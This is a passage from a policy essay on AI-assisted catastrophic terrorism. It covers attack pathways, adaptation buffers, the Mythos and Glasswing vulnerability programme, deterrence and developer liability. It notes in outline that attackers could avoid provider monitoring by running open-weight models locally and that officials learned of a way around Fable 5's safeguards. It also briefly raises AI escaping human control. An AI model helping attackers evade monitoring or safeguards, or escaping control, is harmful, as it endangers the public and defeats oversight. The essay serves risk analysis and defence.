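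The last obstacle applies mainly to groups with a political cause. They need money, recruits and places to hide, and may lose all of these if they kill indiscriminately. A contagious disease could also spread to the people they want to represent. Aum was largely free of this restraint, since its money and recruits came from believers who had cut themselves off from society. The restraint is not permanent either. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians.

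Most attackers also have easier options. On New Year's Day 2025, a man killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck, as many as died in the Tokyo attack. Anyone who mainly wants to kill and be noticed has little reason to spend years on a weapon that will probably fail.

### Three routes to destroying humanity

The obstacles are greatest for someone who wants to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential terrorism" for acts by non-state actors that might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization, whether or not the attackers intend it. The three motives already described (apocalyptic belief, extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism) could each drive a group to try to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider apocalyptic believers dangerous only if they think they must bring about the end themselves. The others are usually content to prepare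 and wait.

A group's motive also limits its choice of method. The environmentalist group RISE wanted to kill everyone except a chosen few who would repopulate the Earth, so it had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three pathways to such a disaster. The most obvious is an existential attack. They think an engineered disease is the only existing weapon of this kind that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons to end civilization, so they would have to provoke a war between states that have them. A future superintelligence might be another means. If building one takes a huge data centre, outsiders would struggle, but a radicalized employee with access might not. All of these would demand extraordinary skill, and provoking a war would also depend on how governments happened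 to react.

An existential spoiler stops other people from preventing a disaster. One example is a saboteur at NASA who wrecks a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid. This takes much less skill than causing a disaster, but it works only if a disaster is already on its way and there is no time for a second attempt to prevent it.

The third pathway, systemic harm, requires neither great skill nor any wish to end the world. For instance, terrorists might kill thousands with an engineered germ, and governments might respond by banning research later needed against a natural pandemic. Or a government might hastily remove the safeguards from a powerful AI to hunt down the attackers. The invasion of Iraq shows how large an overreaction can be, though it did not threaten humanity as a whole. Many other things would also have to go wrong for terrorism to cause an existential disaster this way.

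Each pathway requires rare ability or rare circumstances, so they rate the overall risk as extremely low for now. They add that AI and other technologies may lower the barriers considerably.

### How much a record of failure can show

Suppose ten groups have seriously tried to cause a biological catastrophe and all have failed. If each attempt had a 1 in 4 chance of success, the chance of ten failures would be only 6% (0.75^10), so the record would be strong evidence against odds that high. But the chance of ten failures would be 82% if the odds of success were 1 in 50, and 35% if they were 1 in 10. The record would be only weak evidence about which of these is right, even though one is five times as dangerous as the other.

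The real number of attempts is smaller. Bleek knows of only one non-state effort besides Aum's to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, the 2001 anthrax letters. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 4 chance of success, two attempts would both fail 56% of the time.

Counting years instead of attempts gives a similar result. Righetti estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic, which implies a 95% chance of none in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack. His estimate of about 1% with AI help would imply a 73% chance. This record therefore favors the lower figure only slightly, but it is stronger evidence against the alarming forecasts of the early 2000s. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack had been one half in each decade, the chance of three decades without one would have been one in eight.

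Past failures may also be a poor guide to what a successful attack would look like because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman note, a group able to succeed may not share the features of those that failed. There can be no historical record of human extinction to learn from, because no one would survive to keep it.

The sceptics' case is stronger on how rarely people try, because the record contains more information about the attempt rate in the earlier formula than about the success rate. But people may be holding back partly because they are unlikely to succeed, in which case better odds would bring more attempts. After his failures, Asahara came to suspect that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. A cult leader who saw such weapons work would conclude that they were worth pursuing.

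### Which obstacles AI could lower

The whole record comes from a time when groups had to recruit an expert to get expert help. Some terrorism analysts think AI and synthetic biology could make the old fears realistic, even though they stress how exaggerated those fears were. One reason they give is that the warnings now come from the people who build AI, and no longer mainly from politicians. This is only modest evidence, because AI developers know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of what holds terrorists back.

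Sceptics reply that attackers seldom lacked only knowledge. Aum had plenty of published information and failed anyway, and the Islamic State had money, land and thousands of recruits. This is a strong argument if AI is merely a better search engine, but a weaker one if AI can diagnose what went wrong and suggest what to try next, because Aum was short of that kind of help. Experiments are needed to find out how much practical skill AI can convey.

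AI could also ease the conflict between secrecy and skill. A group could use an AI model for the second opinion that Aum never had, without having to recruit, trust or silence another person. Faster troubleshooting would shorten the project and give the police less time to notice it. Companies that sell AI services can monitor what their customers ask, which creates a new risk of discovery, but a group would avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

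AI would do little to remove the other obstacles. Attackers would still have to obtain plutonium or other supplies, do the physical work and avoid the police. A leader who ignores his best chemist may ignore an AI too. Political groups would still need their supporters, and guns and trucks would still be easier to use. Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, have described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives, which fits terrorists' usual pattern of adopting new tools for familiar methods.

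A group's chance of success depends heavily on how many obstacles AI lowers at once. If a group has a 0.2 chance of overcoming each of five independent obstacles, its chance of overcoming them all is about 1 in 3,000. Removing one obstacle would raise this to 1 in 625, which is still small, and removing three would raise it to 1 in 25. Sceptics who expect AI to help only with knowledge have the removal of one obstacle in mind, while people who expect it to help with secrecy and planning as well are closer to the case where three are removed.

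AI could also let attackers bypass some obstacles by allowing one person to do what used to take a group. Someone working alone has no factions to manage, no accomplice who might lose heart and no supporters to alienate. This would weaken the protection that Kallenborn and Ackerman see in the need for a team. But a lone attacker would have to do all the physical work without the money and buildings that Aum had, and would have nobody to take over after an accident.

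## Preparing for the spread of dangerous capabilities

If AI lowers enough of these obstacles, attackers will benefit as soon as they can get it. Some analysts doubt that anyone can keep it from them for long, and would put most of the effort into making attacks fail, or do less harm when they succeed. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

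### How a capability becomes cheap

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two trends whose effects multiply. The amount of computation AI chips did per dollar about doubled every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together they cut the cost of a fixed level of performance about 3.6-fold a year, or roughly 160-fold in four years.

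If a capability first costs C, and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, someone with a budget of B can afford it after

**waiting time = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r) years**

Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. If training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a group with $1 million has to wait 3.6 years before it can afford to train one. If they fall tenfold a year, it waits two. The wait grows with the logarithm of the initial cost, so if the first model had cost $1 billion, the group would wait only 1.8 years longer at the slower rate.

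Pilz and his co-authors call this widening of access the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, which lets the biggest spenders train stronger models. So the leading companies usually develop a dangerous capability first and still have better models when others reach it. That lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improving a model doesn't make it more useful.

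The waiting time can also be much shorter than the formula suggests. A company may release a model before noticing what it can do, and if someone publishes or steals a model's parameters, others can use it without paying to train their own. Some specialized biological models were cheap to train from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a language model of the same year.

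### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes using this delay to prepare. She calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it.

Toner agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready, but she disagrees that the remedy is to indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading. Governments can monitor the frontier by following only the few largest projects, but to keep dangerous AI from terrorists they would have to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment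 plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

A buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Companies and governments can lengthen it by delaying wide access, which Toner supports for a limited time. They can also lengthen it by seeing the danger sooner, for example by running trials of how much a model helps novices with biological work. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

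Her position is closer to that of many nonproliferation advocates than her title suggests. When she presses them, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, and that they worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists.

Toner does not promise that buffers will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or the repairs could be too hard. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

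### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broader case for defensive technology in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that societies can choose which technologies to speed up, and that pursuing profit will not reliably lead them to the defensive ones. In his view, people need a powerful protector, who may become a tyrant, if attacking is easy, so making defense easier lets them be safe with less central control. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect its decentralized government. He would therefore speed up work on vaccines, air filtering, secure software and similar protections, an approach he calls "d/acc", for defensive or decentralized acceleration. In a 2025 sequel he conceded that AI might advance too quickly for this to work. As a last resort, he suggested a mechanism for cutting the world's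 available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time to prepare.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that safeguards inside a model can be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model lacks. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect against the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

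They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If most software relies on a few approved models, a weakness in one of them exposes everybody, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping a model secret also has little other protection if the model leaks. They recommend resilience instead, including early warning systems, stronger infrastructure and wide access to AI for defenders.

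They argue that existing protections against biological weapons, such as controls on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. That is true of each attempt, but they overlook that there may be many more attempts. If screening stops 99% of dangerous orders, then with one attempt a year, one would get through about once a century. With fifty attempts a year, one would get through about every two years.

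### Nine weeks with Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, which created a buffer before similar abilities became widespread. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said at the launch that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

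Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain.

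Repairs were much slower than discoveries. By Anthropic's count, it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked the company to slow down.

The same update said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to selected users only. Fable 5's safeguards pass risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

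Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed to have learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

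So defenders had nine weeks before the public could use a model of this class. The release did not necessarily end the buffer, because an attacker who cannot get past Fable 5's safeguards still cannot use most of the model's hacking ability. The company expects that someone will eventually find a method that broadly defeats these safeguards. The buffer will certainly end once a model this capable is available without safeguards.

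How much time that leaves depends partly on how far ahead Mythos was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A developer who kept to the old trend would therefore have reached the same level around November. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a clear improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

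The gain in finding flaws is less certain. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain is probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter.

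The backlog remained almost five months after the launch, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records. Of 26,153 findings, the company's ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, both below 2%. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because of the findings they assessed, maintainers rated only 51% as serious, while Claude had rated 92% of the same findings as serious. Still, fewer than a tenth of all the findings had reached a maintainer.

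Anthropic has since responded to both problems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the programme grew by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* promises to shift Anthropic's support from finding flaws to fixing them. Defenders used this buffer well to find flaws but poorly to fix them, which suggests that buffers would be more useful if maintainers had the money and staff to make repairs before the next one opens.

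### Software and old machines

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that dangerous AI should be kept from attackers because attackers have the advantage over defenders. Someone attacking a power grid or water system needs only one weak point, and the operators are often slow to install updates.

Defenders have to fix nearly all of a system's flaws to gain much security. Suppose a hospital's network has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and exploiting each one. The attacker then has an 88% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9^20). Fixing half of the flaws lowers that chance to 65%, and fixing 18 lowers it to 19%. If AI then raises the attacker's chance to 30% per flaw, the two remaining flaws are enough to let the attacker in 51% of the time.

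Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. At that speed, anyone who installs updates a month late would be exposed for most of that month.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the general case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and can test them first. Software makers can also send one repair to millions of machines. The transition was rough, though, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

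This reply is convincing for Firefox, which has a paid security team and updates itself, but much weaker for a hospital scanner or a pumping station whose manufacturer no longer supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. If nobody can patch a machine, its owner can still disconnect it from the internet, replace it, or practise running the service by hand.

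### Slow and fast defences against disease

Biology gives attackers a larger advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that someone who releases a contagious disease has to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a treatment, manufacture it and get it to people everywhere. Having better AI may not help defenders enough either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one.

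AI could speed up vaccine design, but for Covid-19 vaccines, design already took less time than testing and distribution. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March. American and British regulators didn't authorize the first vaccines for general use until December, and many poorer countries waited much longer for supplies.

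Many defences work even when there is no cure and nobody knows which germ to expect. Respirator masks help at once if governments have stockpiled them. Better ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light take years to install, but then protect people even before anyone notices an outbreak. Testing sewage can reveal a new disease early, but this helps only if someone is ready to act on the warning.

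Together, these measures can stop an epidemic even if each is imperfect. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If masks halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and if cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, each infects 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading with either measure alone. With both, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 5.9 million new cases with no measures, about 5,800 with masks alone, and 35 with both.

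The attacker has an advantage, but it is smaller against a society that has already stockpiled supplies and refitted its buildings to clean the air than against one that waits for a vaccine. Refitting may take longer than the buffer lasts, however. If the buffer for novices and known pathogens opened in 2025, as Toner thought, a programme to clean the air in public buildings should have started then.

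### Protection that ignores motive

Resilience is especially attractive against people who cannot be deterred, because an air filter works equally well whether a pathogen comes from a cult, a careless laboratory or nature. Defenders do not have to identify the attacker, understand the grievance or make a threat believable. In the earlier example, flawless threats cut expected deaths only from 2,000 a decade to 1,000, while defences that halved both the success rate and the severity of attacks would cut them to 500.

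Unlike viruses and storms, however, attackers can adapt deliberately. If banks and browsers become hard to break into, a person who wants to cause harm can pick a school or a small town's water supply. Resilience therefore has to reach poorly funded places too, and its benefits are hard to see when it works. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, consider a modern form of civil defence, with countermeasures distributed around the country in advance. But they observe that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear. They say they have found no satisfactory answer to "extreme democratization", the spread of dangerous abilities to almost anyone.

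Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the neglect of resilience to politics. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is currently bad at, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. They fear that governments will choose restriction because it is easier, and that the damage will be greater when restriction eventually fails.

Resilience works best against attacks that a society can survive and learn from. Suppose defences cut an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1%. Over 100 independent attempts, the expected number of successes falls from ten to one, a large improvement if each success is a blackout or a contained outbreak. But the chance of at least one success is still 63%, which is far too high if a single success would end civilization, as in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom".

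Toner expects adaptation to work for misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools, but she is much less hopeful about AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that danger as speculative and think stronger infrastructure would help against it too. But they admit that encouraging open releases of AI models, which they propose, could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

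## Can terrorists and their sponsors be deterred?

The fewer attackers a society can deter with threats, the more it has to rely on patched software, clean air and limits on access to dangerous capabilities. After 11 September 2001, American leaders concluded that threats would stop hardly any terrorists. The Bush administration wrote in its 2002 National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against them.

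*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) disputes the view that terrorists cannot be deterred. It breaks the case for that view into three claims: terrorists are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no "return address" for retaliation. The first claim is the weakest, because deterrence requires only that what terrorists stand to gain or lose has some influence on their decisions. This is true even of suicide bombing, which the political scientist Robert Pape found that groups adopted because it worked well against democracies. The other two claims are harder to answer, and the answer depends on whom a government threatens and with what.

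### What a group can lose

Besides the people who carry it out, a big attack needs leaders, financiers, recruiters and preachers, many of whom have no intention of dying. A businessman who sends money to a militant group has a family, a bank account and a passport. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore advise governments to look for the least committed or most visible people in the network and threaten them while the attack is still being planned.

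A weaker threat can be enough to deter someone early in a plot. Suppose an accomplice values a successful attack at 100 and prison at -100. At the planning stage, the plot has a 5% chance of success, so his expected gain is 5, and a 10% chance of prison (an expected loss of 10) is enough to deter him. By the eve of the attack, the chance of success has risen to 80% and his expected gain to 80, so deterring him would take a more than 80% chance of prison. Prison matters less to a suicide attacker, but even he may not want to spend years on a plan that will probably fail.

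Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring the most committed members by threatening their cause. A state that cannot find a group's members can still arm the government they are fighting, support their rivals or block their fundraising. These threats should matter a great deal to people who value the cause above their own lives. The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political aims, which gave it something to lose if it helped al-Qaeda. The group signed a peace agreement with Manila in 2014, though the agreement does not show how much the threat contributed.

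Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant movement, is a less clear case. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, driving 400,000 people north and killing many civilians, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets into northern Israel throughout. The fighting ended with an agreement that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva thought the agreement had mostly held. A few months after their article appeared, a Hezbollah raid across the border started a war, and in October 2023 Hezbollah began firing into Israel again. Deterrence had probably helped to bring about several quieter years before each of these attacks. Such a delay is valuable when the threat is rockets, but much less so if a single failure of deterrence could kill millions.

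Such bargains also require that a group that holds back end up better off than one that attacks. Schelling made this point when he argued that every threat implies a promise. After 2001 the United States vowed to destroy al-Qaeda whatever the group did next, so its members had little to gain from restraint.

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that no threat can stop a group that will run any risk for aims exactly opposed to a state's own. They think few groups are like this and that, from the American point of view, only parts of al-Qaeda were. Such a group may seem deterred while it saves its strength for a larger attack.

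The few groups that can't be deterred matter more here than in ordinary counterterrorism. Suppose 95 out of 100 terrorist groups can be deterred, but only one of those 95 wants a weapon of mass harm, while four of the other five do. Threats would then work against 95% of terrorist groups, but against only one of the five that might cause a catastrophe.

### The prospect of failure

Denial can discourage attackers whom nobody has identified. Suicide attacks on Israeli forces in Lebanon fell sharply after 1985, once new defences were stopping most of them. The psychologist Ariel Merari told the US Congress that the organizers gave up because the attacks were not bringing results. Groups also care about their reputation. According to George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, al-Qaeda's deputy leader called off a cyanide attack in New York because he thought it would not be inspiring enough.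 This example is only partly reassuring, because he may have wanted a larger attack instead.

Some attackers gain even from failure. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates plotted against aircraft in 2006, 2009 and 2010, although few targets are better guarded. A failed attempt on an airliner still makes headlines around the world. If success is worth 100 to a group and a frightening failure is worth 20, cutting the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the expected gain from 60 to 24. If failure brought no publicity and was worth nothing, the same cut would lower the expected gain from 50 to 5.

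Defences can also push attackers towards easier targets. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less secure than those in the Middle East. Substitution is mostly beneficial when it moves attackers away from weapons of mass harm, because a person who gives up on a pathogen and attacks with a rented truck instead will almost certainly kill fewer people.

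Some scholars add deterrence by delegitimization, which means undermining the beliefs that make violence seem permissible. In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, who had helped shape al-Qaeda's ideology, published a series of articles against its methods. By 2008 al-Qaeda was devoting half its airtime to defending its legitimacy. Delegitimization stretches the meaning of deterrence because it involves no threat, but it can influence people who do not fear death, as long as they care what fellow believers think.

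### Deterring whoever supplies the means

A government can also threaten whoever gives an attacker the means, which strategists call indirect deterrence. It suits nuclear weapons well, because no terrorist group can make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the states that can make them have a lot to lose.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no government would deliberately give terrorists a bomb. A leader who did not care about retaliation could use the weapon directly, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if doing so hides the source. They found that investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the figure was 97%.

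They argue that tracing the sponsor would then be easy, since few countries sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief they wrote the same year, adds that a government would trust only a group it knew well. Pakistan, for example, would be very unlikely to choose Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. By their count, Pakistan was also the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The United States put North Korea back on its list of sponsors in 2017, but there would still be very few suspects.

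A state with so much to lose can be deterred even if it thinks discovery is unlikely. If its leader valued the attack at 1,000 and the loss from retaliation at 100,000, a 1% chance of retaliation would cancel the gain.

The attribution figures are limited because they show how often investigators identified the group, which in many cases wants the credit, whereas a sponsor would try to stay hidden. A president who was 60% sure of the culprit might also refuse to attack a nuclear power. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) urges the United States to develop the best attribution it can but considers the prospects for deterrence uncertain. Decker (2011), in *Before the First Bomb Goes Off*, adds that the science of tracing nuclear material was developing before anyone had fully worked out policies for using it. Lieber and Press reply that investigators mostly rely on intercepted calls,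 informants and tips from allies, and that officials who belittle these abilities weaken deterrence.

Terrorists could get a bomb even if no state deliberately gave them one, a point the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes in its title. Thieves or corrupt insiders could supply the material without any government's consent. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) therefore proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose poorly secured material terrorists had used, even if the terrorists themselves were out of reach.

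This threat is hard to believe. The poorly guarded material that worried analysts most was in Russia and Pakistan, and an American president is unlikely to bomb a nuclear power because a guard took a bribe. A government that feared retaliation might also hide a theft when a warning could save a city. And officials who think theft very unlikely will give the penalty little weight, just as a reckless developer gives little weight to a fine for a disaster it does not expect. Paying for security avoids these problems. By the same article's figures, removing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from Yugoslavia and diluting it cost about $7.5 million.

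### When the supplier is an AI developer

Like a state that sponsors terrorists, an AI company can be located and wants to survive, but the two differ in most other ways. A sponsor chooses which group to support, whereas an AI company serves millions of strangers, and the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn who is running it.

Attribution is also harder when an attack involves AI. The debris of a nuclear explosion contains clues to where the material came from, but a germ or a written plan may not reveal which model helped, if any did. A company's records could show it, but not if the attacker ran the model on their own computer. Even if investigators found months of conversations on an attacker's laptop, they would still have to judge whether the attacker would have succeeded with textbooks and a search engine. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could also make attackers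 harder to identify, through weapons that are hard to trace or disinformation that conceals who was responsible. If so, the 97% figure is a poor guide to attacks that involve AI.

Governments could in principle hold each other responsible for open-weight models, as the negligence doctrine would hold them responsible for uranium. But American companies publish such models too, so the United States would expose itself to the same threat.

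### Making developers pay

Legal liability is the nearest practical counterpart to sponsor deterrence. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* draws on the legal rule of negligent entrustment, which makes people liable if they hand a car or a gun to someone they know is unfit to use it. This rule would be hard to apply directly to AI because a developer usually knows very little about any particular user. Most proposals focus instead on whether the developer took reasonable care with everyone.

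The case for liability is that it makes companies count harm to other people as a cost of their own. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage from 1% to 0.2%. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents $80 million of expected damage a year. But a company that would never pay for the damage saves $50 million a year by leaving it out. If the company had to pay in full, it would install the safeguard without being ordered to. A company worth only $2 billion could lose no more than that, so the safeguard would cut its expected losses by just $16 million a year, and it would still leave the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, if insurers were willing to cover such losses.

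American legislators disagree about how much liability AI developers should bear. Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). These harms include a bad actor using AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). To qualify, a developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) considered the bill very weak and unlikely to pass.

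In law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a company that foolishly but sincerely thought its model was harmless would escape liability under a recklessness standard. It would be liable under a negligence standard, because the court would ask what a reasonable company would have done.

Several federal proposals are much tougher. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would allow claims for both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. If a developer and someone who misused its model had both contributed to the harm, victims could recover the full amount from either, which would help when the attacker is dead or has no money. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that a draft by Representative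 Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, which matters because the victims of an attack are rarely the developer's customers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go beyond damages. Developers could face criminal charges if they omitted reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their AI agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Prison remains a threat to executives even when their company cannot pay damages. Without the words "had reason to know," a company could protect itself by not testing its models. President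 Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so the prospects of such bills are uncertain.

Even under a strict law, victims would have to prove that the model made a difference. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. AI companies would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable, since they have warned about it for years.

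Publishers of open-weight models would be harder to hold to account. The logs a company keeps may become evidence against it, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no such logs, and a foreign publisher may ignore an American court. As Generous and colleagues point out, the United States cannot control what other countries release. A developer that pays for every harm but receives only part of the benefit may also become too cautious and refuse to help people test their own software for flaws. Liability is therefore a promising way to make a few large companies more careful, but it can do little about a model that is already public.

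### Who would be left

Organized groups with political aims are the easiest to deter, because they have leaders, money and a cause to lose. They are also the least likely to want a catastrophe.

Apocalyptic cults are harder to deter, as Aum Shinrikyo and the Order of the Solar Temple showed. Police can still watch a cult's buildings, suppliers and bank accounts, or seize its assets, but this works more by preventing attacks than by changing the leader's decision.

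Lone attackers vary the most in how easily they can be deterred. *The Shattered Leviathan* lists several poisonings that followed the Tylenol murders. In one, a man killed two strangers with tampered Sudafed capsules to disguise an attempt to murder his wife for insurance money. He might well have held back if he had expected the police to catch him. Others mean to die in the attack, and have no financiers or lieutenants whom a government could threaten instead. AI may also let more people work without accomplices, which would leave governments fewer people to deter.

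Severe delusions can make the threat of punishment irrelevant. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was psychotic and had confided his plan to a chatbot, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. The near certainty of arrest or death did not deter him, but the police stopped him before he reached her. Generous and colleagues warn that an AI outside human control might also be impossible to deter, because it may not care about anything people can threaten.

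The earlier example had an average of 0.3 successful attacks a year. If threats stopped everyone who could be deterred, but 20% of these attacks came from people who could not be, an average of 0.06 attacks a year would remain, or a 6% yearly chance of at least one. The table shows how this changes with the undeterrable share, again treating attacks as independent.

| Share of successful attacks by undeterrable actors | Attacks left each year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
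|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 6% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 14% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 21% | 91% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 26% | 95% |

Deterrence could prevent most attacks and still leave nearly an even chance of one within a decade. In practice, threats would not stop every deterrable attacker. If they stopped only half, and the undeterrable share was 20%, an expected 0.18 attacks a year would remain, which is a 16% chance of at least one attack in any year.

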